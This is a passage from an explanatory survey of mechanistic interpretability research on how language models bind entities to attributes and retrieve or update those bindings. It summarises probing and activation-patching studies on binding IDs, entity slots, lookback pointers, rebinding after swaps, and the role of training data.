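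Some texts need more than a single number, however. When one box held several objects, recovering the places of all of them took more than 20 dimensions. Models also use cues other than order to retrieve a pair. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval.

*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) describes a circuit for answering questions about coloured shapes. Models trained only on text search the context separately for the colour and the shape in the question. The two searches share a position index but no information about colour or shape. Models also trained on images instead copy the colour from its own position to the shape's, which creates an explicit pair there.

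*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study that traced variable binding in LLaMA-13B to nine attention heads and one MLP, out of 1,640 components. A component can matter for such a task by writing the tags or by reading them, so a list of important components doesn't by itself show which ones write them.

### A grid of entities and relations

A count of pairs also fails when each entity has several attributes of different kinds. In "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm" and "Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin", the model has to link Berlin to Jose and also represent whether he was born there or lives there.

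Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that the hidden state at each attribute encodes two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation. Together they pick out a cell in a grid:

| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

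In one study, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B processed 1,000 generated short stories in each of five domains, including cities, jobs and products. Each story had three entities with four relations each, for a total of twelve attributes. Linear probes could read the entity number and relation number of an attribute from two to five dimensions of the hidden state, most accurately around layer 15 in Llama. When plotted in two of these dimensions, the attributes roughly formed a grid.

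To test whether the models use the grid, the researchers gave questions by example, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The right answer is "Berlin", because "Perm" indicates the relation and "Jose" the entity. Shifting the relation number at the example city made the model favour the attribute for the next relation, and shifting the entity number at the name made it favour the next entity's attribute. Disturbing the hidden states within the grid's dimensions lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbing them in random dimensions had little effect.

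A further test makes the separate-counts explanation less likely. In one set of stories, each entity gets one attribute before the story returns to the first entity. The window comes from Australia, the glass from Mexico and the keyboard from China, and then the text says that the window "is designed in Germany". Germany is the fourth country mentioned but the window's second attribute. Probes trained on the ordinary stories still assigned most attributes in these stories to the right cells, which a probe that relied on a running count would not do. The hidden state at "Germany" therefore seems to take its entity number from "window".

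In the other set, the relations came in a different order for the second and third entities. Probes trained on the original stories still explained about 80% of the variation in the numbers, so the relation number depends mostly on the relation rather than on the attribute's position in its sentence. The number also partly reflects meaning, because attributes of relations with similar meanings, such as two jobs that a character hates, end up close together.

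The grid's position varies between domains. A probe trained on cities often did badly on products, and Dai and colleagues corrected for this by adding a vector that shifts one domain onto the other. But they computed a separate shift for each cell, so choosing the right shift requires already knowing the entity and the relation. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the domains share a common structure. On real documents from a relation-extraction dataset, the probes worked better the more a document resembled their training examples.

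The grid can be more reliable than the model's answers. In one test, a text says that the nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO in Canada, and that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. When texts contradicted stereotypes, as this one does, Tulu-2-13B gave the right gender in only about 56% of cases. A probe that read the entity number from the hidden state at the gender word linked that word to the right person in 94% of cases, so the model had stored the right pair but often didn't use it.

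Dai and colleagues say they did not investigate how the model creates the grid. They found a small set of middle-layer heads that matter at the end of the question, where the model retrieves the answer, but those heads read the grid rather than create it.

### Two entities at one position

So far each position has held information about one entity. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, asked whether a position can hold more. They wrote 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story, each in four sentences. The sentences suggest one of 15 traits without naming it, for example by saying that a character is bad at poker because his face gives everything away. The researchers then took the hidden states at the full stop of each sentence, from layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3-32B. The embedding of a full stop is always the same, so any information about a character in these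 hidden states must come from the text.

An ordinary probe uses the same direction for "athletic" everywhere. But a model might represent "this character is athletic" and "the previous character was athletic" along different directions. The multi-slot probe allows for this by training several linear classifiers together, one for each slot. For the hidden state $h_t$ at full stop $t$, slot $k$ gives each trait a score:

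$$z_{k,t} = W_k^\top h_t$$

Another set of weights, $R_e$, estimates which slots hold the trait of character $e$ at this position:

$$\alpha_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}(R_e^\top h_t)$$

The prediction for that character combines the two:

$$p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{e,t,k}\, z_{k,t}\Big)$$

At every full stop, the probe has to predict the traits of all the characters so far. It is given no information about what each slot is for.

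With four slots, one slot held the trait of the character the text was describing, and another held the trait of the character before. The probe was almost perfect on the current character and strong on the previous one. It was less accurate for characters further back, except for the first in the list, whose trait stayed readable far into the text.

The two slots are nearly orthogonal, with a correlation of 0.11 between their weights. They also arrange the 15 traits differently, so a single role-specific rotation can't turn the current-entity slot into the prior-entity slot.

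Overall accuracy shows how much each slot adds. The current character accounts for 32 of the 144 predictions in each prompt, and the previous one for 28. A probe that always got the current character right and guessed the rest would score about 27%, and one that also got the previous character right would score about 46%. The actual results are close to both figures:

| Model | One slot | Two slots | Three slots | Four slots |
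|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |

The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The current-entity slot held whichever character was under discussion, and neither slot was tied to a particular speaker. The other slots differed between models and types of prompt, and the slots were no longer cleanly divided when one turn described several characters.

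### Which questions use which slot

Bogdan and Lindsey next tested whether Qwen3-32B uses the prior-entity slot, with shorter lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave."

For the question "Who came after Alice?", they prepared a second list in which Alice and Carol had swapped places, so that David came after Alice. From this list they copied only the hidden states for the sentences about Bob and David. These sentences are the same in both lists, and the only relevant difference is who came just before. The patch moved the model's answer from "Bob" towards "David", and it worked better through the keys than through the values.

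This is induction at the level of entities. In the textbook circuit, the token "Sally" stores the information that "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, the tokens about Bob store the information that the previous character is Alice, and later heads use this to find Bob. The experiment shows that this information depends on the context, but doesn't identify the heads that write it.

The model also uses the prior-entity slot to notice when neighbouring characters have opposite traits. Patching would not have been a fair test, because it could also copy a conflict that the model had already detected. The researchers therefore steered the hidden state at the second character's trait. They estimated the direction for "the previous character has trait $x$" as an average over many lists:

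$$v^{\text{prior}}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[h_i \mid x_{i-1} = x\big]$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state at the trait word of character $i$. For "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", they added a small multiple of

$$v^{\text{prior}}(\text{uncool}) - v^{\text{prior}}(\text{tall})$$

at the word "cool". When they changed the input to the MLP layers in this way, the model became more likely to report a conflict, and the opposite change made it less likely. Changing the keys and values instead did not produce a conflict. An MLP reads only one position, so it can compare two characters only if information about both is there, and the prior-entity slot makes that possible.

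The model does not use the prior-entity slot to answer other questions. To test "Is anyone tall?", Bogdan and Lindsey took a list without a tall character and patched in hidden states from a list in which Alice was tall. Patching at Alice's tokens made the model answer "yes". Patching at Bob's tokens had virtually no effect, although the prior-entity slot there should then encode that the previous character is tall. The result was the same when the model had to name the tall character.

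The prior-entity slot is therefore another case where a probe can read information that the model uses only for some purposes. This is usually harmless, because the model can look up Alice's trait at Alice's own position.

### Two subjects and one object

Some sentences don't have a separate token position for each fact. One prompt in Bogdan and Lindsey reads "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then has to complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares", where the right answer is "drinks". The causal mask prevents the positions of "Alice" and "prepares" from receiving information from "food", which comes later. The obvious place to record both that Alice prepares food and that Bob consumes it is therefore the position of "food".

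The researchers tested 100 such pairs of sentences, with four questions about each. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, also often made mistakes. Even a score of 75% would not show that a model can handle these sentences, because it could store one of the two facts about each object and guess the other. The most reliable models were Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest frontier models in the comparison.

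Two controls suggest that the shared object causes the difficulty. When each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food", most models were almost perfect. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which still has one object but lets the model store each fact at the name that completes it. The controls also change the word order and make the grammar easier, so they don't prove that the model lacks room to store both facts at "food".

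Outside researchers can't inspect the newer models' hidden states, so it is unknown how these models succeed. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possibilities. The models might have a separate vector for each combination, such as "Alice prepares", much like a product code. They might use slots at "food" that keep each name with its verb. Or they might spread the two facts over neighbouring positions, for example one at "food" and the other at the full stop.

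All of these tests required an immediate answer. A model that can write out its reasoning first could restate the sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food", giving each fact its own position.

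## Retrieving and updating stored pairs

A model that has read "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" can store both pairs in its hidden states, for example with binding IDs or entity slots. To answer the question "Who loves pie?", it must find the pair that contains "pie" and bring "Ann" forward to the last position of the prompt, where it produces the answer.

### Addresses and pointers

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurring mechanism for retrieving stored information, called a lookback. While reading the facts, the model stores information that may be useful later (the payload) together with an address. When a question arrives, the model brings a matching pointer to the position that needs the payload. The pointer shapes an attention head's query and the address shapes a key, so the head attends to the address and its OV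 circuit copies the payload from there.

Attention copies information from one source to two places, where the copies serve as the pointer and the address. An induction head needs only one copy, which gives "Sally" the information that "Aunt" came before it, because the second "Aunt" can form its query from its own embedding.

Prakash and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B stories such as one in which Bob fills one container with beer and Carla then fills another with coffee. The model performs two lookbacks when asked what Carla believes her container holds. The first uses the order numbers of Carla and her container to find the drink's order number, and the second uses that number as a pointer to "coffee".

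To separate the number from the drink, they replaced the hidden state at the final colon with the one from another story, in which Carla comes first and pours tea. After layer 56, this made the model answer "tea", so the state already contained the drink. Between layers 34 and 52, it made the model answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The state in those layers must encode something like "the first drink", which the model then looks up in the original story.

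Earlier in the network, the order numbers are present at the characters and containers in layers 20 to 34 and at the drinks in layers 33 to 38. Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model would learn to work this way because it processes the facts before the question, so it is useful to label the facts first and choose among them later.

### One patch, three possible answers

An order number is only one kind of pointer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger compare three:

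- A positional pointer holds the place of the right group in the list, such as "group 2".
- A lexical pointer holds the word from the question, such as "Ann", and finds the word stored with it.
- A reflexive pointer comes from the answer's own token and leads back to it.

All three normally give the same answer, so the researchers built pairs of texts that separate them.

| | Original text | Other text |
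|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They copied the hidden state at the last position of the other text into the original. The model should then answer "jam" if the copied state contains "group 2", "ale" if it contains "Ann", and "pie" if it contains a pointer to "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

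The model might also have answered "pie" because the patch copied a finished answer. To rule this out, the researchers changed the other text so that Ann loves cod, a food that doesn't appear in the original text. Patching just before the layer where retrieval starts did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier state therefore contains a pointer, which can't retrieve anything if the text has nothing for it to match.

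The study covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It tested all nine on two tasks and two of them on all ten tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the pointers are at the last position in layers 16 to 18. With 20 groups in the list, the positional pointer controlled the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one it indicated, so the positional signal was imprecise rather than absent.

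### Why the answer may need a pointer to itself

The other pointer that takes over in the middle depends on word order. In "Tim loves tea", "tea" comes after "Tim", so its position can receive information from "Tim". A lexical pointer with "Tim" can therefore match an address at "tea" when the question is "What does Tim love?"

"Who loves tea?" is harder to answer. The causal mask prevents the position of "Tim" from receiving anything from "tea", so that position has no address that "tea" could match. But "tea" can store a pointer to "Tim". The "tea" in the question fetches this pointer from the earlier "tea" and passes it to the last position, which uses it to find "Tim".

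The mask rules out only the lexical route. An order number would still work, because "Tim" and "tea" both belong to group 4. The reflexive pointer becomes necessary when order numbers are too imprecise, as they are in the middle of a long list. Consistent with this, for middle groups the models relied on the reflexive pointer when the answer came first in its group and mainly on the lexical pointer when it came last.

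Blocking attention in Gemma 2 2B shows that information from the key word in a question reaches the last position both directly and through the token after the key word. The model normally answered 98% of questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 37% when the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the key word in layers 11 to 16, and to 6% when they also stopped the token after the key word from attending to it.

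They then blocked the key word from attending to the list. When the answer came first in its group, blocking the key word's attention to its earlier mention and the token after that mention in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came after the key word, the model was still right 90% of the time, even if the key word could not attend to any of the listed entities in any layer. A lexical pointer can be built from the word in the question, but a reflexive pointer has to be fetched, which may explain why it appears in earlier layers.

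### How models combine the pointers

*Mixing Mechanisms* also fits a formula to the answers. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers. The score for the answer from group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_L[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_R[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of a single group. The weights and widths come from patching experiments with all 8,000 combinations of the three groups.

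For Gemma 2 2B on a task about musicians, the formula reached 95% agreement with the model. This figure measures the similarity between two probability distributions, not the share of answers predicted correctly. A positional pointer that always picks exactly one group scored 44%, less than the 50% for giving every group the same probability. A bell-curve positional pointer without the other two pointers scored 69% to 84%, depending on the answer's place in its group. Much of the gain over the older account therefore comes from allowing the positional pointer to be imprecise.

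The mix also depends on the architecture. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models. The positional pointer had the largest share of the three in all 13 models that use standard rotary encoding in every layer. The other nine, which include Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, vary position encoding between layers, and in these the lexical or the reflexive pointer had the largest share. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

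These models differ in many ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models that other researchers had trained alike. Lexical retrieval was strongest in all three. The ratio of positional to other retrieval fell from 0.30 to 0.14 only when the layers that see the whole text had no position encoding. The accuracy of a probe for a group's place in the list also fell from 94.8% to 82.7%, while a probe for the paired word stayed at 99%.

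The model without long-range position encoding was much better than the standard model at returning several values for one key (80.8% against 35.0%), but worse at choosing among four similar keys. When the keys shared two of their four words, it scored 57.4%, compared with 84.6% for the standard model. These differences also depend partly on training data.

### What happens after a swap

Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the text then reads "Swap the items of Box S and Box R". The causal mask prevents these later words from changing the vectors at "rabbit" and "sock". The model could write the complete new state at the swap sentence, or it could keep the old pairs and apply the swap only when it reaches a question about a box.

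Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested this in Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their results favour a change at retrieval. If the three pairs have binding IDs 0, 1 and 2, the swap acts as a rule for looking them up:

$$\rho(0)=1, \qquad \rho(1)=0, \qquad \rho(2)=2$$

A question about Box R starts with ID 0. The rule changes that ID to 1, and the model retrieves the object stored with ID 1, the sock, without having to relabel it.

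Patching the full stop of the swap sentence affected questions about only one box, which suggests that the sentence did not end with the complete new state. Patching the colon before the answer had a stronger effect on questions about all the boxes. The word "sock" also reached the answer directly from its original position, not through the position of Box R.

The circuit has five groups of attention heads, labelled E to A in the order they act:

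- Group E reads a box's identity from the original description.
- Group D carries it along the swap sentence.
- Group C uses it to update the position that belongs to the box in the question.
- Group B selects the place to look.
- Group A retrieves the object.

In Gemma 2 9B, a reduced circuit of 38 of the 672 heads reached 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model. The same number of randomly chosen heads reached 34%, about chance for three boxes. No group E heads remained in the reduced circuit, possibly because their information was already in the residual stream.

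To test whether group B selects a position or carries the object itself, Oh and Demberg copied only the group's attention pattern from other prompts. One prompt required looking at the rabbit's position, and copying its pattern raised the output score for "rabbit" by 6.79. Another required looking at the sock's position, as the original prompt does, but had an egg there instead. Copying its pattern raised the score for "egg" by only 0.26. Group B therefore selects a position and doesn't carry the object.

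### Changing the query, the keys or both

If group B works by matching binding IDs, changing the ID in the query should move attention to another pair. Swapping the IDs in the keys should do the same, and the two changes together should cancel out. Oh and Demberg estimated the difference between two IDs from averages over many prompts and added it to the queries, the keys or both. The table shows how far attention moved towards the other pair, measured as the change in the log ratio of attention to the two pairs.

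| Model | Random vector | Query | Keys | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.10 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Gemma 2 9B shows the expected pattern clearly. A change of 2.66 multiplies the ratio by about 14, and the effect disappears when both sides change. Gemma 3 12B shows the same pattern much more weakly. In the Llama models, only changes to the keys have an effect, so Oh and Demberg conclude that these models rely mainly on key-side information.

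That can't be the whole explanation. The keys in the original description are computed before the question arrives, so they are the same whichever box the question is about. If these heads attend to different pairs for different questions, the difference must come from the query. The averaged direction may have missed this difference, and Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their method would underestimate information that is not stored along a single fixed direction.

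Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for both sides of a match together in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They averaged the products of queries and keys once for pairs that match on a feature and once for pairs that don't, then subtracted one average from the other. The result shows which directions in the queries correspond to which directions in the keys. With this method, they found binding features in the queries as well as the keys of Llama 3.1 8B, though not in a task with swaps.

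### Adding, removing and observing

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama 13B longer texts in which objects are put into boxes, taken out and moved, and trained probes on the last position. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes predicted whether an object was in the queried box with almost 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Probes that predicted which box an object was in, regardless of the question, stayed below 30% accuracy, where chance was about 12%. The probes also showed no sign that the model applies the changes one after another from layer to layer.

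Adding an object works much like storing one from the original description. The model passes the object's order number through the same directions in the hidden state, although some of the attention heads differ. Removal is cruder because the model marks the object's word as removed without specifying the box. Probes could also read a mark at the box's number, but erasing that mark had no effect.

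This predicts that a model will wrongly omit an object after the text says to remove it from a box it isn't in. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama 13B left the hat out when listing the contents of Box 3 in 84% of such texts, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark at the object's word restored the hat in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's. When the text said that an object was removed and later put into another box, CodeLlama still left it out in 62% of cases, but Llama did so in only 1%.

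An update can also change what a character knows. In the belief stories of Prakash and colleagues, a character who can't see the other's actions doesn't know about the other's drink, so the right answer to a question about it is "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, he knows about her drink. In Llama 3 70B, patching the observation sentence at layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did patching the question and answer positions after layer 31. Between those ranges, the researchers had to patch both places together to change it. A lookback would produce this result, because changing only the pointer or only the address leaves the two mismatched.

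### The unused record at the swap sentence

The swap sentence holds information about the new contents, even though the model fails to use a complete new state. In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) hid the original descriptions from the positions of the question and answer, leaving only the swap sentence visible. That sentence names two boxes but no objects. Three unmodified models named the right object in at most 6% of cases. Training a small adapter that acts only at the question and answer raised accuracy to between 75% and 100%. The adapter can't change what the swap sentence stores, so the information it used was already there.

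A second task used lines of code such as "a = b + 1". Wu and Shomali replaced the stored keys and values for this line with those for "a = c + 1", while the model could still access the values of all the variables. Llama 3.1 8B then answered with the value of c plus one in 64% of cases, up from 1%. So the unmodified model uses the record to decide where to read. The trained adapter could also get the operand's value from the record, mainly from the token "b" in layers 12 to 15 of 32.

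The adapter may do some of the computation itself instead of just reading a stored value. Its accuracy also fell to between 3% and 17% on numbers outside its training range. The experiment shows that the new contents can be recovered from the swap sentence, but not that the model stores them in a ready-made form.

### Pointers into an image

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar process in Qwen3-VL 8B, a model that reads images as well as text. Each image is a row of panels with one shape and one letter per panel, and a typical question is "What is the letter inside the star?"

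At the word "star", 16 binding heads in layers 15 to 21 locate the matching panel. Their queries encode the requested shape, and the image's keys encode the layout. When the researchers replaced both with those from a run on another question and image, the model picked the panel chosen in that run and answered with the letter in that panel of its own image in 95.0% of cases. The binding heads therefore produce a pointer to a panel, and the model reads the letter later.

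Relay heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carry the pointer to the colon where the answer begins. Gaze heads in layers 19 to 34 then follow it to the panel and read the letter. As in the belief stories, patching the colon moves the pointer in layers 23 to 29 and copies the other run's letter from layer 30 on. When the researchers blocked the gaze heads from the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases, because positions between "star" and the colon had also read the letter.

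If several panels contain the requested shape, the model has to keep track of its progress. Gandikota and colleagues took the layer 20 state at a comma from a run that had already listed the letters in panels 2 and 4. They patched it into a run that had listed nothing and had matching shapes in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the state encoded "two answers done", the model should continue with panel 3. If it encoded "panels 2 and 4 done", the model should start with panel 1. In 98.4% of cases the model chose panel 6, so the state encodes "done up to panel 4".

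The model rebuilds this marker after each answer, when the binding heads link the letter just written to its panel. It could not keep passing a running state from one answer to the next, because a later position can only use what an earlier position computed in a lower layer. Each pass would use at least one layer, so the model would soon run out of layers on a long list.

### What has to wait for the question

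The same limit applies to a long series of swaps, and it makes a complete running state hard for a transformer to maintain. Storing labels is easier because the model can do it at many positions in parallel.

| Task | While reading the facts | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Find a pair | Number the groups and store addresses | Build a pointer and fetch the answer |
| Swap objects | Record which boxes are involved | Apply the swap and fetch the object |
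| Remove an object | Mark its word as removed | Make it a less likely answer |
| Find a letter in an image | Encode the shapes and their places | Choose a panel and read the letter |

The pairs also seem to stay at their source. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports that an entity's own colour was only slightly easier to read at that entity than another entity's colour, and that this advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences.

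This division of work applies when the question comes last. If the question comes first, the model can mark the matching items as it reads, as it did with Sen Sharma and colleagues' lists.

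## How training data decide whether a link is computed

Most of the studies so far examined trained models, so they show how a model stores a link but not why it learned to compute one. If every word played the same role throughout the training text, a model could store that role in the word's embedding without using the context. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this by training small models on artificial sequences and controlling how well a token's identity predicted its role.

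### Two rules and a swap

Each input has five tokens. The first three are an example of a rule, and the model has to complete the last two by the same rule:

- ABA: "dog cat dog sun map" continues with "sun"
- ABB: "dog cat cat sun map" continues with "map"

Li and Webb drew four new arbitrary tokens for every sequence, so no single token reveals the rule. The only clue is whether the last token of the example repeats the first token or the one next to it.

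In one experiment, a transformer with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 was trained from scratch. Three heads in layer 1 learned to attend from the last token of the example to its earlier copy. The output of these heads was similar for all sequences with the same rule, whatever the tokens were.

To test whether the model uses this information, they swapped the role. Let $z_{t,\ell}$ be the hidden state at the example's last token after layer $\ell$. Its averages over many sequences of each kind are

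$$r_{A,\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ABA}}[z_{t,\ell}], \qquad r_{B,\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ABB}}[z_{t,\ell}]$$

Both averages cover the same tokens, so their difference should contain only the role. In an ABA sequence, Li and Webb made this change in every layer at once:

$$z_{t,\ell} \leftarrow z_{t,\ell} - r_{A,\ell} + r_{B,\ell}$$

The input is still "dog cat dog sun map", but a model that relies on the role should now output "map". The flip rate is the share of test sequences in which the model switches to the other rule's answer.

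### When a token always has the same role

Li and Webb then restricted which tokens could play which role. At a bias of 100%, half of the vocabulary appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. If "dog" is always an A token, an example that ends in "dog" must follow ABA, and the model doesn't have to check whether "dog" came earlier.

The flip rate fell from 98% without bias to nearly 0% at full bias. Accuracy on sequences like those in training was close to perfect at every level of bias, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference.

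The difference appeared in a test that reversed the roles, so that tokens previously seen only as A were now B, and vice versa. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the model trained without bias still did well, but the fully biased one failed. If "cat" has always been a B token, a model that gets the role from the embedding will mistake "cat dog cat" for an ABB example. A model that compares the tokens will get the right answer whatever role "cat" had in training.

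The model has to use attention even for the shortcut, because it answers at the last position and must bring the role there from the example. The bias only removes the need for the comparison within the example.

The two results are not fully independent, because in this experiment Li and Webb measured the flip rate on reversed sequences, where a fully biased model already fails before the swap. On ordinary sequences, the swap might have worked in that model too, since the two averages would also differ by the embeddings of A and B tokens.

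### Why a large vocabulary discourages the shortcut

Bias alone does not make a model use the shortcut. Models with larger vocabularies handled reversed roles well at every level of bias, even at 100%, where a token's identity was enough to determine its role. With thousands of tokens, learning one comparison may be easier than storing a role for each.

Without bias, vocabulary size also mattered. The flip rate was 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95%, although the ten rules also had longer patterns, such as ABCBA.

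The 5% is hard to reconcile with the 98% in the bias experiment, whose published training curves also come from models with a 100-token vocabulary. According to the paper, both figures were measured when accuracy first reached 95%, but the 98% may come from later in training or from a larger vocabulary.

With 50 or 100 tokens, the 12-layer model's flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after the model had learned to answer correctly. With 50 tokens, a two-layer transformer's flip rate was already 96% when its accuracy converged, compared with 0% for the 12-layer model. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller model lacks the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

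A theorem by Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, helps to explain the effect of vocabulary. It covers tasks where the answer depends only on the pattern of symbols, such as telling "AA" from "AB". The transformer is a simplified one, with a single layer, and training changes only its output weights. With high probability, its error on symbols absent from the training data is at most

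$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $C$ is a constant and $\delta$ sets how likely the bound is to fail. The diversity $\rho$ is 1 divided by the probability of the token most likely to fill a slot in the pattern. If each sequence uses four of $V$ equally likely tokens, $\rho$ is $V/4$. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 therefore reduces $\sqrt{1/\rho}$ from 0.2 to 0.02. More examples shrink only the other term, so the guarantee stays weak for a small vocabulary.

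### Whether the comparison needs attention

Li and Webb next changed parts of the transformer, using 10,000 tokens. The flip rate stayed at 100% when each position had its own MLP weights, and when queries, keys and values all came from one matrix. It was about 90% when a small network replaced the dot product in the attention score. A plain MLP without attention also reached 100% in all five runs.

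This MLP differs from the MLP layers inside a transformer, which process each position separately. Li and Webb padded the input to 16 positions and joined the 16 embeddings, of 64 numbers each, into one vector of 1,024. The first weight matrix therefore has a block $W_j$ for every position:

$$W\,[x_1; x_2; \dots; x_{16}] = \sum_{j=1}^{16} W_j x_j$$

Each number in the result can depend on every token, so the experiment shows that a network can learn the comparison without attention, but it doesn't show that it can do so without combining information from different positions.

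A toy example shows how such a network can compare tokens. Let "dog" be 2 and "cat" be 5, and let one unit compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_3)$ and another $\max(0, x_3 - x_1)$. Their sum is 0 for "dog cat dog" and 3 for "dog cat cat".

Those two units compare only positions 1 and 3, whereas an attention head can use the same weights for any two positions. The plain MLP also has a fixed maximum input length. It took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

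Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, found that long inputs can be a serious problem for plain MLPs. In one task, a network has to infer a linear relation from example pairs in its input. With enough computation, plain MLPs nearly matched transformers on short inputs, but they failed with more than 26 examples. An MLP-Mixer, which alternates between mixing across positions and mixing within them, still worked on long inputs. In a classification task, even plain MLPs handled longer inputs.

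Boix-Adserà and colleagues also prove that plain MLPs trained with standard methods can't generalize to symbols absent from training, however much data they get. This is consistent with the 100% flip rate if Li and Webb tested new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary, as they appear to have done.

The flip rate is also weaker evidence for the MLP than for the transformer. The MLP has no separate hidden state for each token, so the researchers added the role difference to its whole hidden vector. How the MLP represents the role is still unknown.

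### The same test for binding

In a second task, the input has the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and the right answer is "tall". Li and Webb swapped binding IDs, the marks that pair an entity with its attribute, at the final name. Both the transformer and an MLP then gave the other person's attribute in 100% of cases. That rate fell to 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens, but was at or near its maximum with all larger vocabularies.

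Bias had less effect than in the ABA/ABB task. When each token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute, the flip rate fell from 100% to 44%. Knowing that "tall" is always an attribute doesn't reveal whose attribute it is, so the model still has to work out the pairs from the text. That may explain why the drop was smaller, but not why the flip rate fell at all.

### Words that can be nouns or adjectives

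Natural language lies between these extremes. "Green" is usually an adjective, but it is a noun in "the village green". Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, examined how BERT separates nouns from adjectives at different points in its training. They trained probes on ordinary text, then applied them to three kinds of sentence:

- normal ones, such as "The dog is happy"
- switched ones, such as "The happy is dog"
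- ones with random vectors in place of both words, so that only the context can help

Early in training, a probe at layer 7 could often classify the random vectors correctly, but by the end it was at chance. On the switched sentences, the probes increasingly classified words by their usual part of speech. On normal sentences, layer 7's advantage over the embeddings nearly disappeared. BERT seems to work out the part of speech from context at first and later store it in the embeddings. Random vectors are unlike anything a trained BERT normally receives, so the test that uses them may exaggerate the change when taken by itself.

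Other grammatical properties also became easier to read from earlier layers as training went on. However, dependency relations and distances in the tree, which depend on the other words in the sentence, did not become easier to read from the embeddings.

In a small artificial version of the task, Anand and colleagues varied the share $\varepsilon$ of tokens that could be either a noun or an adjective. A model that only memorizes is right about half the time on these tokens, so its accuracy can't exceed

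$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

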